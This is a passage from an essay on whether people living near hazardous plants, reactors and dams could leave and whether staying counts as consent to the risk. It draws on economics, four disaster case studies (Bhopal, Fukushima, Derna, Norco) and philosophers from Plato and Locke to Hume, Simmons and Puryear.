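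A household may therefore stay even though it dislikes the risk a great deal, because moving costs more than the reduction in risk is worth to it. Suppose one neighbour would pay $10,000 to be rid of the plant and another would pay nothing. If moving costs $15,000, both stay, and an observer who sees only that they stayed can't tell them apart.

The calculation also assumes that people can pay what safety is worth to them. A family with $800 in the bank can't spend $11,640, however frightened they are. Their spending on safety will be low, and someone who infers preferences from spending may conclude that poor people place little value on safety.

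At higher risks, it is even harder to interpret staying as a considered choice. If both risks were 100 times greater, moving would be worth nearly $300,000 to each person, and most people who knew this and could afford to leave would go. Many of those who stayed would probably be unaware of the danger or unable to leave.

House prices distort estimates of the value of clean air for the same reason. Economists commonly make these estimates by comparing prices and wages in cleaner and dirtier places, assuming that people move freely between them. *Migration and Hedonic Valuation* (Bayer, Keohane and Timmins, 2006) allowed for the cost of moving and estimated that the median American household would pay $149 to $185, in 1982–84 dollars, for a one-unit reduction in particulate matter. This was three times the estimate that the conventional method gave with the same data. People seem to value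 clean air far more than where they live would suggest.

### Who moves in

When a household leaves, another usually moves in, so the total number of people exposed falls only if the home stays empty or the new household is smaller. The newcomers are likely to have less money, because prices near a hazard tend to fall once buyers learn about it, and lower prices matter most to people who can't afford to live elsewhere. This is an example of what economists call *residential sorting*, in which households with different incomes and preferences end up in cleaner or dirtier places.

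The fall in price compensates later buyers for the risk, if they knew about it, but not existing owners. Currie and colleagues found that houses within half a mile of a new toxic plant lost about $14,000 in value on average. The owners took that loss and couldn't avoid it by selling, because buyers would offer them the lower price. On Sunstein's criteria, a later buyer who knew about the risk faces it more voluntarily than the original owner, although both have the same exposure.

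The economist Charles Tiebout suggested in 1956 that people "vote with their feet" by moving to places that offer the public services and taxes they prefer. *Do People Vote with Their Feet?* (Banzhaf and Walsh, 2008) tested this idea with changes in air quality. Its model predicted that more people would live in a neighbourhood after its air improved, but that average incomes there would rise relative to other neighbourhoods only if the improvement was large. A small improvement might attract people from both richer and poorer areas, leaving the average much the same.

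The data strongly supported the idea that households move in response to air quality. This is good evidence that many people can and do leave polluted places. But the data are totals and averages, so they don't show that any particular family could have left.

Sorting can also mean that the people who put up with pollution don't benefit when it ends. If a plant closes or installs better filters, the area becomes more attractive and rents rise, so tenants who lived beside it for years might have to move. Wang (2021) found that environmental improvements benefit owners more than renters, and can leave low-income renters worse off once the housing market has adjusted.

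### Whether the plant or the poor residents came first

American hazardous waste sites are disproportionately near poor and minority neighbourhoods. Companies and officials may have chosen those neighbourhoods for the sites, or poorer people may have moved in afterwards because housing was cheap, which lawyers call "coming to the nuisance". The order matters here because someone who moves in after a site opens has at least had a chance to live elsewhere.

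The legal scholar Vicki Been raised this question in a 1994 article in the *Yale Law Journal* that re-examined two earlier studies. Around four landfills in the south-eastern United States, residents had been disproportionately black before the sites opened, and the black share of the population did not rise afterwards, which suggests that the landfills were placed where black residents already lived. In Houston, she found that neighbourhoods became poorer and had a larger share of black residents after waste sites arrived, so the housing market seems to have played a part there. In a national study three years later, Been and Francis Gupta found little evidence that the arrival of a hazardous waste facility substantially changed who lived nearby.

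Paul Mohai and Robin Saha reached a firmer conclusion in *Which came first, people or pollution?* (2015), finding that companies had disproportionately put facilities where many poor and minority residents already lived. They looked at everyone within a set distance of each facility, whereas older studies often compared census tracts with and without a facility. Tracts vary greatly in size, and a facility at the edge of one may be closer to the people in the next. White residents had often started to leave these neighborhoods before the facilities arrived, so a researcher who looked only at later changes might blame the facilities for a trend already under way.

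Brooks Depro, Christopher Timmins and Maggie O'Neil argued in *White Flight and Coming to the Nuisance* (2015) that population totals can't show whether moving contributes to unequal exposure to pollution. A neighbourhood might have 60 white and 40 Hispanic households in one census and 50 of each in the next. Ten white households may have left and ten Hispanic ones arrived, or 30 white households may have left and been replaced by 20 other white households and ten Hispanic ones. The totals are the same, but far more households moved in the second case. When Depro and colleagues modelled individual moves in Los Angeles, they found that moving contributed to unequal exposure, because white households appeared willing to give up more than Hispanic households to avoid pollution.

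The rental experiment makes that last finding hard to interpret. If landlords in cleaner areas ignore inquiries from people with Hispanic names more often, some Hispanic families will stay in polluted areas even though they want to leave as much as anyone. A model that doesn't account for this will underestimate how much those families value clean air.

Mohai and Saha's evidence is probably the best guide to hazardous waste facilities nationwide, and it suggests that many poor and minority residents lived near the sites before the facilities opened. Coming to the nuisance can also happen at the same site, since a company may choose a poor neighbourhood and the plant may then make it poorer. But a claim that residents chose to live beside a plant needs evidence about when they arrived.

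### Each resident may be able to leave, but not all of them

Even if every resident could afford to move, they might not all be able to. The philosopher G. A. Cohen explained why in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). He imagined ten people locked in a room with one key. Any of them could use it to leave, but the door would then shut for good behind the first person out. Each person is free to leave as long as nobody else uses the key, but the group is not free, because at least nine must stay.

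Cohen argued that many individual workers could escape their position by opening a small business, but only because most of the others didn't try. Similarly, a family living near a plant can sell their house because only a few neighbours are selling and someone is willing to buy. If all 500 households on an estate put their homes on the market in the same month, prices would collapse and many homes wouldn't sell.

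Even if every house sold, the buyers would then live beside the plant. For nobody to live there, the homes would have to stand empty and somebody would have to bear the loss, which is $75 million for 500 houses worth $150,000 each. A government or the operator could pay that, so the residents are not trapped in the way Cohen's prisoners are, but they can't all get out through the ordinary housing market.

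A defender of the plant could reply that this matters only if everyone wants to leave. If only three families want to go and all three can sell, a lack of buyers isn't keeping anyone there. That reply is fair where few people object to the risk, or where the wider town has plenty of empty homes. It is weaker where most residents would leave if they could, and it doesn't help the people who buy the three houses because they can't afford anywhere else.

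Cohen's argument doesn't deny that each resident could move, and someone who tells a particular family that it could may well be right. But it is a mistake to infer that the whole neighbourhood could move, and that the people beside the plant could therefore all have avoided living there.

### When departures put pressure on the operator

If moving away forced plants to become safer, it would help the people who stayed. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how leaving can lead an organization to improve, though his main examples are customers who stop buying from a company. When enough customers leave, revenue falls and managers have a reason to fix the problem. Customers can also complain, which Hirschman called "voice".

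For departures to work this way, the people who leave have to take away something the operator needs. Neighbours of a chlorine plant generally don't buy its chlorine, so their moving doesn't reduce its sales. It might even help the company by lowering the price of land for an expansion.

Hirschman also saw that departures can weaken complaints. The customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they are also the ones who would have complained most effectively. He had noticed this with Nigeria's railways, where dissatisfied customers switched to lorries. The railways could rely on public money, so losing these customers did little to make managers improve the service, and it removed some of the people most likely to demand changes.

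Something similar can happen near a plant. Suppose a chemist, a lawyer and a retired safety inspector on the same street all oppose the plant. If they sell to families who work long hours and have never been to a planning meeting, the operator faces less opposition. The number of people at risk may be the same, but the remaining residents have lost the neighbours who knew how to read a safety report.

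Departures do sometimes put pressure on an operator. If falling house prices reduce a town's tax revenue, the council may press the plant to cut its emissions. If the law lets owners sue for the lost value of their homes, a court can use the reduced sale prices to calculate damages. The effect is more direct when workers leave, because the plant can't run without them. An operator that keeps losing trained staff has to raise wages or make the work safer. If it repairs a leaking valve to keep its staff, people living nearby benefit too.

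## Bhopal, Fukushima, Derna and Norco: could residents have left?

Average moving costs and house prices don't show whether people at a particular site could have left, so this section looks at four well-known cases: a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, two dams above the Libyan city of Derna, and the Shell plants at Norco in Louisiana. The useful questions in each case are whether the residents or the hazard came first, what residents knew, what leaving would have cost, whether a warning came in time, and what happened to those who left.

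Residents may have two chances to leave. They can move house in the years before an accident, which takes knowledge and money, or flee once it has begun, which takes a warning and the strength to go. Some may have only one of these chances, such as a healthy labourer without the savings to move house, or a frail pensioner who has a valuable home but is too weak to flee.

### Bhopal, 1984

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticide, escaped from a plant in Bhopal, the capital of the state of Madhya Pradesh. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company.

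Estimates of the Bhopal death toll vary widely. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports 3,800 immediate deaths, mostly in the slum beside the plant. Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024) puts the toll at up to 10,000 within three days and more than 22,000 overall. An exact count is probably impossible because relatives buried or cremated many of the dead before anyone registered them.

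The Bhopal plant was there before most of its nearest neighbours. According to Peterson's *Bhopal Plant Disaster* (2008), much of the land beside it was still empty when the first buildings went up in 1968–69, although some established neighbourhoods were less than two miles away. Other factories then opened nearby and brought a fairly reliable electricity supply, and people looking for work built huts on the vacant land. Much of that land belonged to the state, which was less likely than a private owner to evict them.

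But the plant became far more dangerous after it opened. At first, workers there only diluted and packaged pesticides, so a family that built a hut by the fence in 1975 had moved next to a packaging plant. The company did not begin large-scale production of MIC, the chemical that would kill their neighbours, until the early 1980s.

Officials had tried to move the plant instead of the people. In 1975, planners set aside a district for hazardous industry about 15 miles from the centre of Bhopal, and a local commissioner ordered Union Carbide to relocate. Amnesty International reports that the company and some people in the state administration successfully opposed the order. That October, the national government licensed the company to make and store methyl isocyanate on the existing site. In 1976, the state planning board classified the plant as "general industry" instead of "hazardous industry",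 which allowed it to expand there.

Relocating the plant would have protected everyone nearby, including families who could never have afforded to leave. It would have been neither exit nor refusal, because the neighbours could have kept their homes and the company could have gone on making pesticide.

In April 1984, eight months before the leak, the state gave those families a reason to stay by certifying that squatters near the plant owned the 50 square metres or so on which their huts stood. Peterson explains that the ruling party wanted their votes, officials had accepted they couldn't move the settlers, and the certificates were also meant to protect people from fraudsters who posed as landowners and charged them rent.

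The neighbours had good reason to think the plant was dangerous. A leak of a different gas, phosgene, killed a worker in December 1981, and another leak put 25 workers in hospital two weeks later. In October 1982, a leak sent hundreds of residents to hospital, according to Udayavani's *Bhopal lawyer foresaw 1984 gas tragedy, sent notice to Union Carbide*. Shahnawaz Khan, a Bhopal lawyer, served a legal notice on Union Carbide in March 1983. Madhyamam's *Bhopal lawyer predicted 1984 gas tragedy but was unable to prevent it* reports that the company denied his claims.

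Even so, people who knew about these leaks didn't know what a large release of MIC would do or how to protect themselves from it. Union Carbide knew more, and had described MIC in a confidential 1974 report as a "poison to humans" if inhaled.

Moving away beforehand would have helped. *Bhopal, Dunsmuir and TRPA1*, a review of the evidence on exposure, puts concentrations above 25 parts per million in the worst areas and below 1 in mildly affected ones. Living on higher ground also helped, because the gas was heavier than air. A 1984 report in The Spectator noted that the well-off tended to live on top of the hills around the city, where the gas did little harm.

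Few people in Bhopal's slums could have afforded a house on a hill. Until April 1984, the squatters had no legal title to the land, so they had little to sell. Shrivastava reports in *Long-term recovery from the Bhopal crisis* that nearly a fifth of the city's population lived in 156 slum settlements, many of them beside hazardous facilities. A family looking for the cheapest housing away from Union Carbide's plant might therefore have ended up beside another hazardous facility.

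On the night of the Bhopal leak, the warning was almost useless. The alarm sounded at about 12:40 a.m., but after a few minutes staff shut off the sirens that people outside could hear. Residents began to smell the gas at about 1 a.m. Police told them to run, and many who ran inhaled large amounts of gas and died. Nobody had told them to lie on the floor indoors with a wet cloth over their faces. Shrivastava says this gave effective protection, though it may have worked less well in a draughty hut right beside the plant.

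Nearly 400,000 people fled the city that night and in the following days. Another 200,000 left two weeks later, when the government set out to neutralise the MIC still in the plant. Many never came back, which is one reason researchers don't know the full health effects.

Other people took their place. In 1991, the government began paying 200 rupees (about $8) a month to everyone who lived in the 37 wards it classed as affected, including many who had arrived after the leak. These newcomers had not been exposed to the gas, but Amnesty International reports that toxic waste left at the site still contaminates the soil and groundwater.

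### Fukushima, 2011

The towns around Fukushima Daiichi existed long before its first reactor started up in 1971. Everyone who lived nearby knew about the power station, and many worked there. But the government and the station's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had long assured residents that a severe accident was extremely unlikely. In 2008, the company's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, far above its defences, but residents didn't know this. For most of them, leaving would have meant giving up a job, a house or a farm to avoid a risk that officials described as negligible.

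On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. That evening, the government issued its first evacuation order, which covered everyone within 3 kilometres of the plant. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament later found that only about 20% of people in the plant's host town knew of the accident when the order was issued.

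The next day, the government extended the order to 20 kilometres. It told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors, and later encouraged them to leave. The evacuation largely succeeded in protecting residents from radiation. Most people in the compulsory zone got out before the largest releases of radioactive material, and no resident died of acute radiation sickness.

Some people, however, fled into more danger. Thousands of residents of the town of Namie went north-west to the district of Tsushima, where some of the heaviest fallout later landed. The government had computer forecasts of where the fallout might go but did not give them to the town in time.

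For frail people, the journey could be deadly. The parliamentary commission found that 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant died by the end of March from complications related to the evacuation. Fukushima prefecture has since recognised more than 2,300 deaths as disaster-related, a category that includes deaths from exhaustion and interrupted medical care. This figure includes people who had lost their homes to the tsunami, so it doesn't measure deaths from the nuclear evacuation alone.

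The most detailed evidence comes from Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013), in *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*. They used records from five of the eight nursing homes in Minamisoma, a city partly within the 20–30 kilometre zone, to compare residents' death rates in the five years before the earthquake with those in the months after it. The records covered 715 people, 328 of whom were living in the homes on the day of the earthquake.

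By the end of the study, 75 of those 328 had died. The death rate had risen from about 15 to about 40 per 100 person-years, 2.7 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.5). At the earlier rate, about 28 would have died over the same period, so there were roughly 47 extra deaths.

The increase varied greatly between homes:

| Nursing home | Residents on 11 March | Deaths afterwards | Death rate compared with before | Average number of moves |
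|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 23 | 3.8 times | 2.9 |
| 2 | 50 | 12 | 3.0 times | 2.6 |
| 3 | 50 | 9 | 1.6 times (not significant) | 3.1 |
| 4 | 69 | 25 | 3.9 times | 1.7 |
| 5 | 87 | 6 | No increase | 1.0 |

Distance doesn't seem to explain the difference between the homes, since Nomura and colleagues found no significant link between how far residents travelled and how likely they were to die. Home 5 moved its residents about 240 kilometres in suitable vehicles, with government help and good continuity of care. Residents of homes 1, 2 and 3 travelled about 300 kilometres without government help, and on arrival they had simple floor mattresses and no medical supplies for three days. But home 4 also had suitable vehicles and government help, and its mortality increased the most. Its residents needed more intensive care than those in home 5, which was a rehabilitation facility with its own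 medical service.

The first move was about twice as deadly as later ones. This may be partly because the frailest residents died after the first move, so those who moved again were stronger.

The study can't show how many of the 47 extra deaths the evacuation caused, because it had no comparison group that stayed and staying would also have been dangerous. Food, fuel and medical supplies were running short, and homes 1 and 2 had no heating before the evacuation.

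Radiation alone would probably have killed far fewer residents. A standard estimate in radiation protection is that a dose of one sievert adds about five percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer. If all 328 had stayed and received 20 millisieverts, this implies

$$328 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 \approx 0.3$$

extra deaths from cancer. Even at five times that dose, the figure would be under two. More than three-quarters of the residents were at least 80, so many would have died of something else before a cancer had time to develop. But the people who decided to evacuate didn't know how much radiation would escape, and a much larger release would have changed the calculation.

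The government called evacuation from this zone voluntary, but Nomura and colleagues explain that all the residents left, regardless of their health or care needs. For a resident with advanced dementia, somebody else made the decision that the government had left open.

At the peak, more than 160,000 people were living away from their homes in Fukushima prefecture. Many stayed away for years, and some never returned.

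### Derna, 2023

Derna is centuries older than the two dams whose collapse destroyed much of it. The city lies where a river valley, the Wadi Derna, meets the Mediterranean, and engineers built the dams above it in the 1970s to protect it from the valley's repeated floods. Its residents were therefore in a different position from people beside a chemical plant. Removing the dams would have brought back the old flood risk, so residents needed the dams to be maintained.

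Storm Daniel reached the Derna area on 10 September 2023. Both dams collapsed that night and released an estimated 30 million cubic metres of water.

Experts and officials had published warnings. In 2021, Libya's state audit agency reported that nobody had maintained the dams, although the government had allocated more than $2 million for the work in 2012 and 2013. In a 2022 study of the valley, published in a Libyan university journal, the hydrologist Abdelwanees Ashoor warned that a large flood would be catastrophic for the city and called for regular maintenance of the dams.

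The warnings were public, but residents may not have known about them. A shopkeeper in Derna had probably heard about earlier floods from his parents, but was much less likely to have read an audit report or a hydrology paper. The warnings also recommended that the authorities repair the dams, not that residents move.

Leaving Derna had been difficult for years. The Libyan National Army, one side in the country's civil war, began a siege of the city in August 2016 and restricted movement in and out. It attacked in May 2018 and took full control only in February 2019. Moving to another city after that meant starting again in a country with two rival governments. Moving uphill within Derna would have protected most families from the floodwater, but they would have had to know that the dams were unsafe and find a home they could afford on higher ground.

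As the storm approached Derna, people received conflicting instructions. Officials told some residents near the seafront to leave because they expected the sea to flood the area. The security authorities also announced a curfew, which kept people at home. The mayor later said he had ordered an evacuation, but many survivors said officials had told them to stay indoors.

The advice to leave the seafront also addressed the wrong danger. Someone who left a flat by the sea for a cousin's flat beside the wadi would have moved into the path of the flood. The lower dam was only about a kilometre from the city, so people had minutes at most once it broke. A warning had to come before the dams failed to be useful.

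The government reported 4,540 deaths and 3,297 people missing. If all the missing died, the toll was 7,837, or nearly 8% of a city of about 100,000. In the first days, the United Nations cited 11,300 deaths, a figure it later withdrew, and the mayor feared as many as 20,000. The true number is hard to establish because the flood carried many bodies out to sea and killed entire families, leaving nobody to report them missing.

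Tens of thousands of survivors had to leave their homes, some for higher parts of Derna and others for different cities. Most left after the flood had destroyed their neighbourhoods, too late for moving to protect them from it.

### Norco, from the 1950s to 2002

Norco is an industrial town on the Mississippi, upriver from New Orleans. Its Diamond neighbourhood consisted of four streets beside a Shell chemical plant. Many of its black residents were descended from slaves, sharecroppers and farmers who had worked the same land, according to *Shell Games* (2000) by the Louisiana Bucket Brigade, an environmental group that supported the residents' campaign. Shell bought land there and built the chemical plant in the early 1950s. Oil refining in Norco began earlier, but many of the families had been there even longer.

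The residents knew more about the danger than most people who live near a plant. In 1973, gas escaped from a Shell pipeline and drifted into the neighbourhood, where a spark from 16-year-old Leroy Jones's lawnmower ignited it. The fire, which came without warning, killed him and Helen Washington, who had been napping on her porch. In 1988, an explosion at the plant killed seven workers and damaged homes. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Black residents of Diamond win fight with Shell Chemical for relocation 1989-2002* reports that Margie Richard, who lived in Diamond, founded Concerned Citizens of Norco in 1989.

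The group asked Shell to pay for residents to move. Residents had always been free to sell, but few buyers wanted a house beside the plant, and the money from a sale might not have bought a similar house somewhere safer. Older residents had also grown up when racial segregation kept black families out of many other neighbourhoods. A wooded strip still separated Diamond from the mostly white part of Norco when Shell bought it, and a company representative called the strip "a racial division" in L'Observateur's *Diamond residents protest Shell game*.

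Shell first offered to buy homes on only two of the four streets, to create a green belt around its plants. L'Observateur's *Richard sees Shell plan as threat* reports that Shell offered market value plus 30%, with a minimum of $50,000 for a residential lot and $5,000 for moving expenses. Richard took the offer as a threat to "move or else".

Her reaction makes sense given how the plan would have affected people who stayed. A woman on one of the other two streets might have seen the sister who looked after her children move away, while her own house would still have been next to the plant and even harder to sell. *Activists dissatisfied with buyout proposal* (Gray, 2002) reports that protesters objected that the plan would split up families.

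In June 2002, Shell extended the offer to all of Diamond. Gray's *Shell makes peace with neighbors* (2002) sets out the terms:

- Owners could sell at an appraised value, with a minimum of $80,000 for a house and $50,000 for a mobile home.
- Those who preferred to stay for at least five years could have a home-improvement loan of up to $25,000.

The minimum price mattered because a 30% bonus doesn't help much if a house has lost most of its value. The owner of a house with a market value of $40,000 would have received $52,000 plus moving expenses under the earlier offer, but at least $80,000 under the new one, which gave them a better chance of buying a home elsewhere.

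Shell didn't accept that it was paying people to escape harm. In New Pittsburgh Courier's *Company town* (2013), a spokeswoman said the offer had nothing to do with residents' health concerns. Both sides said in a joint statement, reproduced in CorpWatch's *Concerned Citizens of Norco Reach Agreement with Shell Chemical*, that the agreement had resolved their differences.

Shell wanted the land as a buffer, so the buyout could reduce the number of people living beside its fence, whereas an ordinary sale would have put another family in the same house. But residents had to protest for decades to get the offer, and those who left lost the neighbourhood where they had grown up.

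Richard moved with her mother to a suburb of New Orleans, which took her away from the plant but left her exposed to hurricanes, as she had been in Norco. A few years later, she had to flee Hurricane Katrina, E Magazine reported.

### How the cases compare

| | Bhopal | Fukushima | Derna | Norco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who was there first** | The plant, before most of its nearest neighbours, but not yet making MIC | The towns | The city | Many of the families |
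| **What residents knew** | About earlier leaks, but not how to survive MIC | About the reactors, but not the company's tsunami estimate | About past floods, but probably not the state of the dams | About fatal accidents and pollution |
| **Main cost of moving beforehand** | Access to work and a home with little sale value | Jobs, houses and farms | Finding a safer home after a siege and civil war | Low house prices and separation from family |
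| **Whether a warning came in time** | No | Yes for most, but some received poor information | Some people heard warnings, but instructions conflicted | No, in 1973 |
| **What happened to those who left** | Some died while fleeing, and many never returned | Most avoided high doses, but evacuation harmed many frail people | Most left after the flood, when it was too late to avoid it | Owners sold to Shell, and the community broke up |

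Residents were most able to leave safely where someone else paid for or organised the move. Shell's money helped people leave Diamond when they couldn't sell at a useful price, and home 5 in Minamisoma moved 87 frail people without a measurable rise in deaths.

These four cases can't show how many people near ordinary sites could leave. Bhopal, Fukushima and Derna are famous for their disasters, but most plants, reactors and dams operate for decades without a comparable one. Poor maintenance makes accidents more likely, so a list of disasters will include a larger share of poorly maintained sites than a random sample would. Norco is also unusual, because few neighbourhoods get a company to buy them out.

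Studies of disasters also tend to miss people who already moved away. A family that left the Bhopal slum after the leak in October 1982 isn't on any list of the dead or injured from 1984. If thousands of families did the same, leaving was easier than the records suggest, but if few did, it may have been harder or people may not have thought it necessary.

The cases refute the claim that everyone near a hazard can get away safely, because even one nursing-home resident who was too frail to travel is a counterexample. To find out how common it is for people to be unable to leave safely, researchers would have to choose sites at random before any accident, ask households what they know and what they could afford, and keep track of those who move away.

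## Whether staying near a hazard counts as consent

Many people who could move away from a plant stay. Step 2 of the argument from the plant to AGI is that these people have accepted the plant's risk. Philosophers have debated a similar inference for more than two thousand years, mostly by asking whether someone who keeps living in a country has thereby agreed to obey its laws.

A citizen's consent would oblige her to obey her government, while the consent of someone living near a hazard would give a company the right to expose her to danger. In both cases, anyone who claims that a person consented has to explain how she could do so just by staying where she lives.

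### Plato and Locke on agreeing by staying

In 399 BC, an Athenian court sentenced Socrates to death, and his friend Crito urged him to escape from prison. In *The Speech of the Laws*, an excerpt from Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines how the laws of Athens would reply. They would say that an Athenian who comes of age and dislikes the city may take his goods and go wherever he likes, but that anyone who has seen how the city administers justice and still stays has made an "implied contract" to obey it. Socrates had almost never left Athens except on military service, and at his trial he could have proposed banishment as his penalty.

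Besides being allowed to leave, the Athenian in this argument has had time to see how the city works, keeps his property if he goes, and may try to convince the city that a command is wrong if he stays.

A new chemical plant tends to lower the value of the houses beside it, so a homeowner there often can't move away without losing money. She also can't easily see whether the company maintains its alarms.

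Plato's argument rests only partly on Socrates' having stayed in Athens. Socrates also imagines the laws claiming something like a parent's authority over him, because they regulated his parents' marriage and his own education. A chemical company has no such claim on the people who live near its plant.

In *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1689) applied the idea much more widely. He held that only a person's own consent could subject him to a government, but few people had ever given it expressly. He concluded that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its roads gives tacit consent to its laws. This consent lasts only as long as the person has the land or uses the road, and it doesn't make him a member of the society, which takes an express promise.

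By Locke's standard, a lorry driver who spends two minutes passing a chlorine plant has consented to its risk for that time, even if he doesn't know what the plant makes. A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, objected that nobody can give binding consent without meaning to. He also pointed out that if living somewhere is enough, every government has the consent of everyone in its territory, however badly it treats them. In the same way, every plant would have its neighbours' consent, even if its owners had disconnected the alarms to save money.

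### Hume's objections

Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying can express consent only if the person thinks the matter depends on his choice. Most people, he argued, believe they owe allegiance to their government because they were born under it, so it makes no sense to say they consented by staying.

Hume also doubted that most people had a real choice. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages isn't free to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and would have to jump into the ocean to get away from the ship's master.

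Few people near a plant are as trapped as the man on the ship, since leaving would not usually kill them. But many, like him, did not choose their situation. Many families at Fukushima and Norco, for instance, lived there before the hazard existed. The peasant more closely resembles a family that rents the cheapest rooms in town and cannot afford a deposit elsewhere.

Hume then asked what would happen if a ruler forbade his subjects to emigrate. They would lose the choice to leave, but he doubted that anyone would think they no longer owed the ruler allegiance. If he was right, their allegiance did not depend on their freedom to leave.

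Suppose someone defends a plant by saying that its neighbours could move. Then the local housing market freezes, and nobody can sell or rent for two years. If the defender would let the plant keep running during that time, they must think that something other than the neighbours' consent justifies the risk, such as the jobs or the small chance of an accident.

Hume thought the truest tacit consent was that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. The equivalent near a plant is someone who studies the risk contours, visits the street when the plant smells, and then buys a house there because it is cheap. There is a much stronger case that this buyer accepted the risk than that the family next door did, because the family already lived there when the plant opened.

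Hume called consent the best foundation a government could have, but thought it so rare that authority usually had to rest on something else. Likewise, a company that lacks its neighbours' consent might still have some other justification for running its plant.

### Simmons's conditions for tacit consent

Simmons defines consent as giving someone else a special right to act where normally only the person consenting is free to act. He thinks people often give it tacitly, for example by staying silent when the chairman of a board asks for objections. He sets five conditions for silence to count:

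1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
2. There is a reasonable period for objections, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting doesn't have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

The first three conditions rule out misunderstandings. A board member who was asleep, or who thought the vote was tomorrow, hasn't consented by staying silent. Condition 4 would fail if members could object only by doing a backward handspring, and condition 5 would fail if the chairman sacked and imprisoned everyone who objected. Simmons admits that some people might call silence under such a threat real but non-binding consent, but either way the chairman gains no right.

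The table below applies the conditions to three households near a plant, treating a refusal to live there as the way to object.

| Condition | Family who lived there first | Tenant who arrived later, uninformed | Buyer who read the safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Knows that consent is at issue** | Rarely | No | Possibly |
| **2. Has a period to object** | Not a definite one | No | Yes, before buying |
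| **3. Knows when it ends** | No | No | Yes, on signing the contract |
| **4. Can object easily** | Depends on savings and the housing market | Depends on finding another home | Yes, by buying elsewhere |
| **5. Can object without ruin** | Usually, but not always | Usually | Yes |

The buyer comes closest to giving tacit consent. But even she may not meet condition 1, because she can know about a danger without knowing that others will take her presence as agreement to it. The residents of Diamond knew about the fatal accidents at Norco, but it doesn't follow that they knew, or had any reason to think, that living in their own homes gave Shell permission to endanger them.

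A planning hearing may give the first family a definite period to object, but if the council approves the plant anyway, a mother who spoke against it faces the same risk as a neighbour who said nothing. The decision may bind her as a collective authorisation, but it doesn't mean she consented, and she can still avoid the risk only by moving.

Philosophers disagree about how hard moving can become before staying no longer counts as consent. Joseph Tussman, writing about emigration, argued that an unpleasant alternative doesn't make a choice involuntary. Simmons replied that a voluntary act isn't necessarily a sign of consent. He asked whether a prisoner freely chooses to stay in prison if he has a knife and could get out by wounding himself badly enough to go to hospital.

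Simmons thought that even a government that helped poor people to emigrate might not satisfy condition 5, because most people value their home, family and friends above everything else and can't take them along. This is less of a problem near a plant, because someone who moves two miles away can still see her family and friends. Simmons's conclusion about countries therefore doesn't apply to every street beside a factory.

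Whether staying counts as consent can also depend on who stays and when. A young couple who stay in the years before an accident might have consented to the risk by doing so, but a nursing-home resident too frail to flee has not.

### Approving of a plant, or benefiting from it

People also use "consent" to mean approval. A retired engineer may admire the chemical plant at the end of his road, but admiring it doesn't give the company any rights. His neighbour may hate the plant and still have signed a document accepting its fumes in return for $5,000. Simmons thinks that only acts like signing can create rights and obligations, and that philosophers have often confused such acts with approval.

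This also undermines a popular argument against Locke, that living in a country can't amount to consent because outlaws and revolutionaries live there too. Simmons answers that an outlaw could have consented to a government he despises, just as people can make promises they don't intend to keep. Whether he consented depends on whether he performed an act of consent, whatever he thinks of the government.

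Simmons suspects that Locke confused consenting with taking benefits. People who enjoy the safety and roads that a government provides may owe it something out of fairness or gratitude, whether or not they agreed to anything. Someone might similarly argue that a town should put up with a plant because it depends on the plant's jobs and taxes.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* distinguishes accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. A man who takes a job at the plant accepts a benefit. If the council uses the plant's taxes to mend a pensioner's road, she merely receives one, because she couldn't have avoided it without moving house. Even if she owes the company something for the repair, it isn't obvious that she owes it the right to expose her to chlorine.

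### The case for consent by residence

Several philosophers think that living somewhere can count as consent. In *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation* (1987), Harry Beran argued that adults who remain in a state can consent to its authority, provided they have suitable alternatives. He thought states would have to change before this condition was met, for example by letting regions secede and setting aside territory for people who don't want to belong to any state. Michael Otsuka, in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), argued that residence could bind people who had a fair share of the world's resources and could therefore afford to live elsewhere.

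For people living near a plant, fair alternatives would at least include homes they can afford that aren't beside another hazard. Bhopal's slums, many of them beside other hazardous sites, didn't meet that standard.

In *Consent by Residence*, Puryear (2019) defends the stronger view that most residents of liberal democracies have already consented to their governments by staying, even without reforms. He responds to the objections that most people never intended to consent, didn't know they were consenting and couldn't leave.

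Puryear addresses intention with the example of a sign at a port terminal in Barbados, which stated that entering counted as consent to a search. He walked in to reach the town, not to give consent. But he had read the sign, so he could hardly have complained if an officer had searched his bag. The example is convincing. If an equally clear sign stated that moving near a chemical plant counted as consent to its risks, a newcomer who had read it couldn't deny consenting on the grounds that she had moved there only for the cheap rent.

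Puryear argues that people can consent without knowing it if they ought to have known. Beran had made a similar point about citizens who fail to think through what belonging to a state involves. Puryear adds that educated adults know they submit to a country's laws when they visit it, so they should realise that they also submit to their own country's laws by staying there.

Simmons doubts that ordinary people think about citizenship this way. The argument is weaker still for industrial hazards, because residents often can't find out what they are supposed to know, and a company that withholds the facts can't treat its neighbours' ignorance as negligence. Union Carbide's neighbours, for example, couldn't read its confidential report on methyl isocyanate.

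Puryear uses an example from another of Locke's works to argue that someone who can't leave may still be staying voluntarily. A man wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and is glad to stay. Puryear concludes that staying is involuntary only for people who stay because they have no alternative. He guesses that this is probably true of fewer than a tenth of Americans, though he cites no survey.

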